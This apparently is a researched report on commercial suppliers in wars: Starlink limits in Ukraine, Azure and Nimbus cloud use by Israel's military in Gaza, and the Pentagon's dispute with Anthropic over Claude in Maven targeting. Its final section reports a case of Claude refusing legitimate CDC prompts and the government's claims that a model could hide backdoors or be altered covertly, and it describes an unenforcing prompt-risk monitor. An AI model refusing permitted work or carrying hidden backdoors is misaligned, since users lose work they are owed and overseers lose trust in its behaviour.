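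The limits came when relations between Kyiv and Washington were strained. Trump blamed Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries for high energy prices ahead of the US midterm elections, and US officials had threatened to stop warning Ukraine of Russian missile launches. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that Pentagon leaders had received a message from inside the White House that Starshield for Ukraine needed to be slowed, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request, and the White House did not answer questions about whether anyone else there had. Axios's sources denied that the administration had any role, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026).

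The limits could not have stopped the refinery attacks directly. Kirill Lyukov, who works on drones at a Ukrainian military charity, told Militarnyi that Ukraine cannot use Starlink over Russia, where the refineries are. Ukraine's defence ministry had sought US approval and more than $1 billion in funding to change that, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. If the White House did order the slowdown to protect the refineries, it was punishing Ukraine elsewhere in the war for attacking them. Lyukov suspected political pressure but did not rule out a software fault.

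Musk and senior US officials have contradicted each other about who can limit Starlink, and Musk has also contradicted himself. On 15 October he said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so the military or the president would decide on any limits. Within a week Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose limits under its own terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that decisions on Starlink access belonged to the company. After service returned, Musk adopted their position. "We simply enforced our terms," he wrote, saying that Ukrainian troops had used a gap in the rules for drone strikes, according to Zoria (2026), in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*.

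His two accounts could both be true, since a company can enforce a neglected rule because an official has asked it to. The decision more likely than not had a political origin, given what the Reuters sources said and a senior Ukrainian official's statement that Kyiv had been told it was a White House decision. But all of these sources are anonymous, and the contract that might settle the matter is not public.

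Nine senators, four of them Republicans, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine. The office declined and suggested that they try the Air Force and Space Force, according to Meduza's *Pentagon watchdog declines to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine* (2026). It considered the question a contractual matter, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026).

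On 12 November, Zelensky reported new disruptions along the entire front and in occupied areas, and said that Russian drones were getting through because interceptors could not reach them in time. SpaceX told Kyiv the cause was a technical issue, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*. But it told Axios it had made no change, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits* (2026). The next day, Shaheen and Coons wrote to Musk, asking him to preserve all records of the restrictions and to say by 30 November who had authorised them.

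Germany pays for Ukraine's Starshield service under a contract that runs to April 2027, according to Militarnyi's sources. Neither Germany nor the Ukrainian army could restore the service in October. Ukrainian officials spent two days calling the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon to find out who could.

### Russia's warning about commercial satellites

In October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation". He meant commercial satellites that the United States and its allies were using in the war. Few listeners could have doubted that this included Starlink, though he did not name it.

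Russia is not publicly known to have physically attacked a commercial satellite since then. It showed that it had the means in November 2021, when it destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile. But Starlink has many thousands of satellites, so shooting down a few would barely affect the service, and the debris would endanger Russia's own spacecraft and China's. Firing a missile at a US company's satellite would also risk a direct confrontation with the United States.

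In May 2024, as Russia opened an offensive near Kharkiv, Ukrainian units there reported that new Russian jamming had slowed or cut their Starlink connections. Russia may also be looking for a way to attack the whole network at once. In 2024 the United States accused it of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, which Russia denied. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that two NATO countries' intelligence services suspected Russia of working on a weapon that would scatter clouds of small pellets in Starlink's orbits. Some space specialists doubted this because the pellets would also hit Russian and Chinese satellites.

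Until February 2026, Russia had another reason to leave Starlink alone, since its own troops were using it. The whitelist largely removed that reason. On the day SpaceX cut off the Russian terminals, a clip circulated of state television host Vladimir Solovyov suggesting that Russia attack the satellites or the factories that make the terminals. Solovyov often makes such threats, and Russia has not acted on this one.

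## Israeli military use of commercial cloud and AI in the Gaza war

Ukraine turned to foreign clouds because Russian missiles could reach its servers, whereas the Israeli military needed more capacity. Its own large computing units ran short within weeks of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the unit that processes data for the whole army, told a conference in July 2024 that the ground invasion of Gaza in late October had overwhelmed its systems and exhausted its resources. The army then decided to "go outside, to the civilian world" for computing power and AI tools, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*. The screen behind Dembinsky showed the logos of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's cloud services.

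Most of the detailed evidence comes from leaks, mostly about Microsoft. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, worked with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the *Guardian* on records from Israel's defence ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. The Associated Press separately reviewed internal company data. Nobody has published comparable figures for Google or Amazon, so Microsoft may look more important to the war than it was.

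### The surge after 7 October

The Israeli army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its pre-war level, according to the Associated Press investigation *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). The army's use of Microsoft's computing power rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war, and the data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes.

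The defence ministry's records show a smaller increase in AI use. +972 Magazine reported that monthly consumption rose sevenfold in October 2023 and was 64 times the pre-war level by March 2024. The two investigations used different records and starting points, which may explain the gap. Neither multiple is a good measure of how much AI the army used, because it was using very little commercial AI before the war. It only started buying GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, in August 2023.

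The storage figures are more informative, since a doubling to 13.6 petabytes means that the army put about as much data on Microsoft's servers in nine months as in all the years before. The ministry's records again suggest slower growth, with average storage use 60 per cent higher in the first six months of the war than in the preceding four. But a six-month average would naturally be lower than the level after nine months.

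The army also bought people's time. Between October 2023 and June 2024 the defence ministry paid Microsoft $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support. That is about $530 an hour, and roughly the work of 13 people employed full time. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Revealed*, the *Guardian*'s account of the same documents, wrote that reliance on Microsoft surged during the most intensive phase of the bombardment. Thirteen engineers are few beside an army, but dozens of units had bought a service in which Microsoft's experts join the customer's own team. An intelligence officer who built a surveillance system with Azure staff before the war described them as "people who are already working with the unit". (Azure is Microsoft's cloud.)

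### From intercepted calls to targets

Translation made up about half of the AI services the ministry bought from Microsoft in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter. The rest included speech-to-text and automatic document analysis tools. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which bought the models through Azure.

An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the army used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and voice messages gathered through mass surveillance. Analysts could then search the text for terms and patterns. The officer used Azure to find a conversation between two people within a 50-page document, for example, or to find people giving each other directions. Analysts could check such passages against the army's own AI systems to work out where someone was, or start with those systems and check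 their output against the text.

The army built those targeting systems itself. Israeli press reports in 2023 and 2024 described two of them: the Gospel, which proposes buildings to bomb, and Lavender, which rates people as suspected militants. In the officer's account, the commercial services processed intelligence that analysts could combine with the targeting systems' output, but did not choose targets themselves.

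The link between Azure and targeting rests on what unnamed officers have told journalists. The commercial records list what each unit bought but not how the unit used it. Ofek, the air force unit that manages the database of potential targets, was a customer, but it might have used Azure for something else. +972 Magazine inferred operational use partly because about a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet. The inference is reasonable, since an army has little need to isolate routine administrative systems. Two sources in Israel's signals-intelligence agency, Unit 8200, also said that military intelligence had bought Azure storage and AI for gathering intelligence. None of these reports traces a particular air strike to a commercial service.

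Errors made by the commercial tools can affect targeting. One intelligence officer told the Associated Press that bad machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew had led to targeting mistakes. The army says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but listening to the original recording takes an extra step. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can add sentences nobody spoke. The data the Associated Press saw did not identify which OpenAI models the army used, so it is unclear whether Whisper was among them.

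The Israeli military told the Associated Press that AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy" and had often helped it to minimise civilian casualties. By then more than 50,000 people had died in Gaza and Lebanon, according to the health ministries there. No one can tell from the death toll whether the tools made individual strikes more or less accurate, because the toll also depends on how many strikes commanders ordered and how many civilian deaths they were prepared to accept. An army that finds targets faster can also bomb more of them, so more accurate strikes would not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

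### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon serve the Israeli state under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that they signed in 2021 for an initial seven years. EFF, a US digital rights group, points out that Israel's Finance Ministry announced it as a cloud service for "the government, the defense establishment and others". Microsoft bid for the contract and lost, but kept selling to the defence ministry under separate contracts. Israeli security sources say the army made extensive use of Nimbus infrastructure during the war, including the large data centres that Google and Amazon built in Israel.

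In October 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call described the terms of Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon, using leaked Finance Ministry documents that included a final version of the contract. Pearls and Irritations' *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, a reprint of +972's article, reports that the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or they later change their policies. A company that suspended or restricted access would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may store any data and use any service, as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

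Israeli officials drafted these clauses two years before the war. They feared that a foreign court might order the companies to stop serving Israel, or that employees and shareholders might pressure them to. One document described the danger that the companies would decide a customer was "causing them damage" and stop selling to it.

Another clause applies when a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to tell Israel. Within 24 hours of handing over the data, the company must pay Israel a sum in shekels based on the telephone dialling code of the country whose court issued the order. The payment is 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the company concludes that the order forbids even this signal, it must pay 100,000 shekels (about $30,000). The officials noted that the arrangement "might collide" with US law.

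Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Google said it was false to imply that it was involved in illegal activity, and Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law baseless. None of the three denied in these replies that the contract bars suspension. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, but insisted that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. Even if that is true, it may mean little, because The Intercept reported in 2024 that Google and Israel had agreed on "adjusted" policies in place of the usual ones.

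A clause of this kind makes it expensive for Amazon to switch off a server, though it cannot physically prevent it. The location of the data centres probably matters as much, because Israel is both the customer and the host state, and its courts and police could act against a company that tried to withdraw.

The companies reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they accepted the terms. If so, Israel's tender favoured suppliers willing to give up their power to refuse.

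### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

On 6 August 2025, the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and internal Microsoft documents that the *Guardian* had obtained.

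The project began before the war, in late 2021, when the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate area for it within Azure. Until then, the unit had stored the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects on its own servers. Azure let it store the calls of millions, and several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Microsoft says that Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

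By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio, or more than 35 hours for every Palestinian in Gaza and the West Bank. An unknown share of the data belonged to other units.

The wartime surge in demand explains only part of this dependence. Sariel told Microsoft that the material was too vast for military servers alone, but he chose the cloud nearly two years before the war. One source familiar with the project said that buying servers and processors would have cost significantly less. Others in the unit were uncomfortable about keeping sensitive material abroad. Lawyers at Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations could lead to orders restricting service, and that the Netherlands was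 working on a similar law.

An intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that enthusiasm for storing calls from Gaza grew during the war, once the army expected to control the territory for a long time. Three intelligence sources said the unit's cloud archive had helped the army plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. The archive also often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said colleagues searched it for an excuse when they lacked a good reason to detain someone there. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

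A senior Microsoft source told the *Guardian* that the company had instructed Israeli defence officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft had no obvious way of noticing violations. If the three intelligence sources are right, the army used the archive in ways that at least came close to violating that instruction.

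The Israeli military first replied that it worked with civilian companies under legally supervised agreements and complied with international law. After the article appeared, it denied in a second statement that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. Microsoft's findings contradicted that denial seven weeks later.

### Microsoft's review and partial cut-off

Microsoft (2025) had already investigated once, announcing in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Fortune reported that the statement appeared to be the company's first public acknowledgement of how deeply it was involved in the war. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the defence ministry did on other companies' clouds. Its finding therefore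 did not cover the air-gapped systems or Nimbus, where much of the army's most sensitive work may have taken place.

After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct another review. The review found evidence for parts of the *Guardian*'s story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had cut off some of the services that one of the ministry's units was using. Microsoft said its terms of service prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

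According to Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the reviewers looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and not at the ministry's files, because the company had promised its customers privacy. Billing records can show how much data a customer stores in the Netherlands and how much transcription it buys, but not whether the files contain intercepted calls or training videos. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

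Any cloud company that tried to police a military customer would face this limit. Armies and banks use commercial clouds because the provider promises not to look at their data. A provider that keeps this promise will usually learn of misuse from billing records, its own staff or the press, and of these, only press reports led Microsoft to act.

Microsoft has never published a list of what it disabled. Its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released on 4 June 2026, mentions "specified" subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. Israel's Ministry of Defense still receives software, professional services, Azure cloud and Azure AI, including translation. Microsoft had described its business with the ministry in almost the same words in May 2025, before it disabled any services. Its cybersecurity work for Israel also continued. The announcement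 that it had disabled services concerned one of the dozens of Israeli military units that had bought Azure services.

### Where the data went

Microsoft's decision came seven weeks after the *Guardian*'s report. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the report, according to a *Guardian* article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the *Guardian*'s request for comment, and there is no public confirmation that the data arrived there.

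Lawfare reported that Israeli military officials told local news outlets the unit had expected the cut-off, backed up its data beforehand and suffered no damage. The officials had reason to play down the loss, but their account is consistent with that of the *Guardian*, whose reporters had no such motive, and Microsoft does not claim to have deleted or frozen the archive.

The unit may still have had to spend money and engineers' time adapting any programs it had built on Azure's transcription and search tools. Nobody outside the army knows whether analysts went without any of their tools, or for how long.

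If the archive did go to Amazon under Nimbus, the cut-off had the perverse effect of moving the calls from a provider with weak restraints on the army to one with almost none. Microsoft could enforce its terms of service against the army, at least when someone told it about a violation, but Amazon has reportedly agreed not to enforce its own. The calls may also have moved from a European country, whose courts might have intervened, to data centres in Israel.

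### The role of staff protest

Microsoft employees had been campaigning against the Israeli contracts for more than a year before the cut-off. Their group, No Azure for Apartheid, protested outside the company's annual developer conference in May 2024, and an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the next year's conference. In July 2025, 60 investors holding $80 million in shares, a tiny stake in a company worth trillions, asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misuse AI. In August, workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at the headquarters in Redmond. A dozen employees were fired or arrested after protests, according to The New Arab.

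The protests contributed to the first review, which Microsoft said was a response to concerns from employees and the public. That review cleared the company. The second reached a different conclusion after journalists published precise allegations based on leaked documents, and Smith thanked the *Guardian* for them. Leaks and interviews therefore probably did more than the protests to bring about the cut-off, though the two are hard to separate because a campaign inside a company may persuade someone to leak.

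Google's employees had less success. The company fired 28 of them in April 2024 after sit-ins against Nimbus, and the contract continued. The contract reportedly bars Google from suspending service, which would have made it hard for management to meet the protesters' demands even if it had wanted to.

### What has followed

Rights groups welcomed Microsoft's decision but wanted the company to go much further. The next day, Amnesty International (2025) called on Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel. In May 2026, Amnesty joined EFF and three other groups in a letter asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. EFF complained that the company had still not said exactly which services it had suspended.

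That month Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli business would leave. EFF cited reports that the company had fired him, and several other managers also left. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) cites sources who said the inquiry had examined how employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between their duties to the company and their support for the army after 7 October. Senior figures at headquarters worried that some of these employees had not been fully open about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists.

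Microsoft's June 2026 summary does not mention the departures, but it promises changes that would address part of the problem. The company will review national security deals more carefully before signing them and examine how it manages employees' security clearances from foreign governments. Such clearances can oblige employees to keep a customer's secrets from their own managers. Microsoft will also periodically check how its policies apply when political circumstances or sensitive projects change. Employees can now report concerns anonymously through an internal portal.

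None of these measures lets Microsoft see what a military customer stores. In July, IPJC (2026), a faith-based group in Seattle, published a shareholder proposal for the board to report on how well the company detects misuse. According to the proposal, Microsoft may be unable to identify other serious violations, since the *Guardian* uncovered this one and the company's own checks did not. In August 2026, a year after the protest encampment, its organisers were still demanding that Microsoft cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

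### Could Microsoft have acted during the heaviest fighting?

Microsoft acted during the war, nine days after Israeli ground forces began their offensive into Gaza City and two weeks before the ceasefire. But a similar decision in late 2023, at the height of the bombing, would have hurt the army far more, because it had just run out of its own computing power and was looking for more. Moving 11,500 terabytes takes almost four weeks on a link of 40 gigabits per second, the minimum that the Pentagon requires of its own cloud suppliers, even if the owner has somewhere to put the data. Without warning of a cutoff, Unit 8200 could have lost the use of its archive for at least that long.

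Microsoft could have suspended the accounts from its own offices, but it probably could not have reached the air-gapped systems. Its contracts do not seem to have prevented a suspension, since it faced no reported penalty for enforcing its terms in 2025. Lack of knowledge and lack of willingness were greater obstacles. Headquarters says it did not know about the surveillance, and the employees most likely to know worked closely with the army. In the weeks after 7 October, Microsoft was giving the Israeli government emergency help to find hostages. Cutting off military intelligence then would have put the company in open conflict with Israel, and very likely with the US government, which was sending Israel weapons.

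It is also uncertain whether a sudden cut-off would have protected civilians in Gaza. Analysts with less searchable intelligence would probably have produced fewer new targets, but commanders could have kept bombing with older or poorer information. If the army's account of its AI tools is right, losing them would have made strikes less accurate, but the officer who saw mistranslations lead to targeting mistakes gives some reason to doubt that account.

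Microsoft says that in the first weeks of the war it approved some of the Israeli government's emergency requests and refused others, though it has not disclosed which. Refusing a new request, as Musk did when he declined to extend Starlink to Crimea, was easier than withdrawing a service that the army already used. Unit 8200 had been building on Azure for more than three years by the time the *Guardian* published its report.

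## The US military's use of Claude and the dispute with Anthropic

Microsoft enforced its terms of service after learning from newspaper reports what Unit 8200 was storing on its servers. Anthropic's terms for the US military, by contrast, had barred two uses of Claude from the start: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. The company refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Claude. The next day the United States went to war with Iran, using targeting software that relied on Claude.

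### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. The version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

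A strike planned in Maven begins with computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images. They draw a yellow box around a possible target in live video, and an analyst checks the label. The user selects the target, and the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons in the area by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next.

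In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from exercises, so it is better evidence of speed than of accuracy in a real war.

Claude became part of the system later. It is a large language model, so it works mainly with text, and Palantir's software connects it to Maven's data. Analysts can use it to ask questions about documents they upload, or to build assistants that use their unit's information. It can also look for patterns across thousands of detections the vision models have made over time. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyses US satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop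 possible courses of action. Claude therefore probably helps people decide what a set of detections means and how to respond, rather than spotting missile launchers in photographs.

An unnamed official at the same agency told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Neither figure comes with published measurements. Some of what CSIS reports about the language tools comes from unpublished Palantir documents, which describe what the software can do but not how often soldiers use it.

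Unlike Palantir's commercial customers, Maven's users could not choose among many companies' language models, because the system runs on classified networks and Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models there. It did so through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. If Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months, it reached about 80,000 by May 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor".

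### Venezuela and the first day of the Iran war

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Press reports citing unnamed people said the military had used Claude in the operation through a Palantir system. The reports did not establish what Claude did, which could have been anything from summarising documents to helping plan the raid.

Court records support part of this account. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. The judges who reviewed the case noted press reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was Maduro's capture, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which quotes their opinion at length. A senior official has confirmed that Claude played some part in an overseas operation,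 but the link to Venezuela still comes from the press.

According to the best-known figure from the Iran war, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven. Claude supplied Maven's language tools at the time, and press reports, based largely on unnamed sources, said the military was using Claude in the war.

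The figure of 1,000 targets counts strikes that Maven helped with in some way, and many may have involved only its maps or vision models, so the figure does not show that Claude chose them. The number of targets a military can hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has in range. US planners had years to study fixed sites in Iran before the war, so much of the target list probably existed already. No public evidence shows how many of the strikes would have been slower, or would not have happened, without a language model.

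### From contract talks to a ban

Before 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public, allowing uses including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. These facts, and most of the chronology that follows, come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

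In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", which would have removed every limit except the law. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

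Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael exchanged draft wording by email from December to early March. *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026) lists three accounts of what soured the talks, all of which could be true: Anthropic's questions about the Maduro raid, its answers to a hypothetical question about automated missile defence, and its refusal to delete a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". The phrase covered information that the government obtains from commercial data brokers.

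Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from defence systems on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of instead using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. On 26 February Amodei refused publicly, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

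At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. In the same post, he said the company would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. Civilian agencies moved faster, and the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week.

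Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Anthropic received the designation the next day in two letters, each relying on a different law, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (by about 1 September). Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law.

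### Did the Pentagon stop using Claude?

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which tracks the case. But Maven's users could keep using Claude during the phase-out, including in the opening months of the war, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has completely stopped using it.

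On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the President's order and the designation before her. The government then lifted the labels and cleared the way for employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, an Associated Press story published by AM 590 The Answer. The Pentagon could still continue removing Claude, because Lin had not required it to keep Claude and, on 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other law.

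*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported on 25 September, more than three weeks after the 180-day limit, that the latest ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude. This wording suggests that Claude had not been fully removed, though a phrase in a news report is weak evidence. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that it finished the removal.

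Lin cited April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had meanwhile begun deploying Mythos, a newer model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

There is no confirmed replacement for Claude inside Maven either. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, have all agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. CSIS could not establish which of their models, if any, would run in Maven. Palantir says its software can work with many models, and Karp, its chief executive, said in March that the company would "probably" integrate others. Michael attributed the delay to the amount of work it takes to connect a model to a classified system.

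Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon was calling Claude a danger while requiring the company to keep supplying it. Officials may have exaggerated the danger, or they may have believed in it but had no replacement ready. Michael's admission about relying on one vendor makes the second explanation credible. That would make this a good example of surge dependence, since the military kept using a product during a war after formally judging it unsafe to buy.

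### The government's argument

The government mainly argues that a military cannot rely on a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product will support. Thayer (2026) made this argument most clearly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders would have to plan for a possible refusal, even if none ever came.

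Michael set out the official reasoning in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that it could get worse as the company introduced new data.

He also relied on two episodes. At a meeting on 4 December, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. An officer facing an incoming missile has no time for such a call. The other episode was the executive's question about the overseas operation, which Michael wrote raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

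Once the case reached court, government lawyers stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. They argued instead that the company could secretly alter a model before delivering it, to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. They said the Pentagon might not notice, because AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", as a Justice Department lawyer put it at a July hearing covered by Fortune. In May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle had told the appeals judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

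The revised argument has some basis in how these models work. Anthropic trains Claude to behave in line with certain values, and this training can make it refuse a legitimate request. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts. Nobody alleged malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix. But a targeting officer who had the same problem during an attack could not wait for a fix.

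But this is true of every language model, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic in particular, largely because the company had openly named two things it would not support. Such openness could mean that a company is willing to resist in other ways, but a company that intended sabotage would have good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

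### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic replied that its limits had never been secret. It said they were in the terms while the Pentagon vetted the company, gave it a clearance and expanded its work, and that no official had called the limits a security risk.

Anthropic also denied having a kill switch. According to evidence it gave Judge Lin, once it hands a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it has no access to the model and cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself after delivery. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, contains a monitor that scores the risk of prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The government offered no evidence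 against this account.

Anthropic could therefore only hold the military to a contract, whereas SpaceX can disconnect a Starlink terminal in minutes. If a unit had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, the only technical barrier might have been the model's own refusal, and Anthropic would have had no direct way of finding out. The limits were thus less of a threat to operations than Michael's memo suggested, but they also offered less protection to the people they were meant to protect.

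Amodei defended the two prohibitions partly on technical grounds. He told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the prohibitions would have barely limited what the military wanted to do. But the disputed phrase about bulk data may explain why neither side gave way. US agencies can often buy personal information from brokers without a warrant, and a language model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals. Such profiling might be lawful but still fit what Anthropic meant by mass surveillance.

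Anthropic also disputed the two episodes in Michael's memo. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in approving operations beyond the usage limits. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation the executive had asked about. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. These offers are hard to reconcile with a plan to hold the military hostage, though they would not have solved the immediate problem, since replacing Claude would take months and the country was about to go to war.

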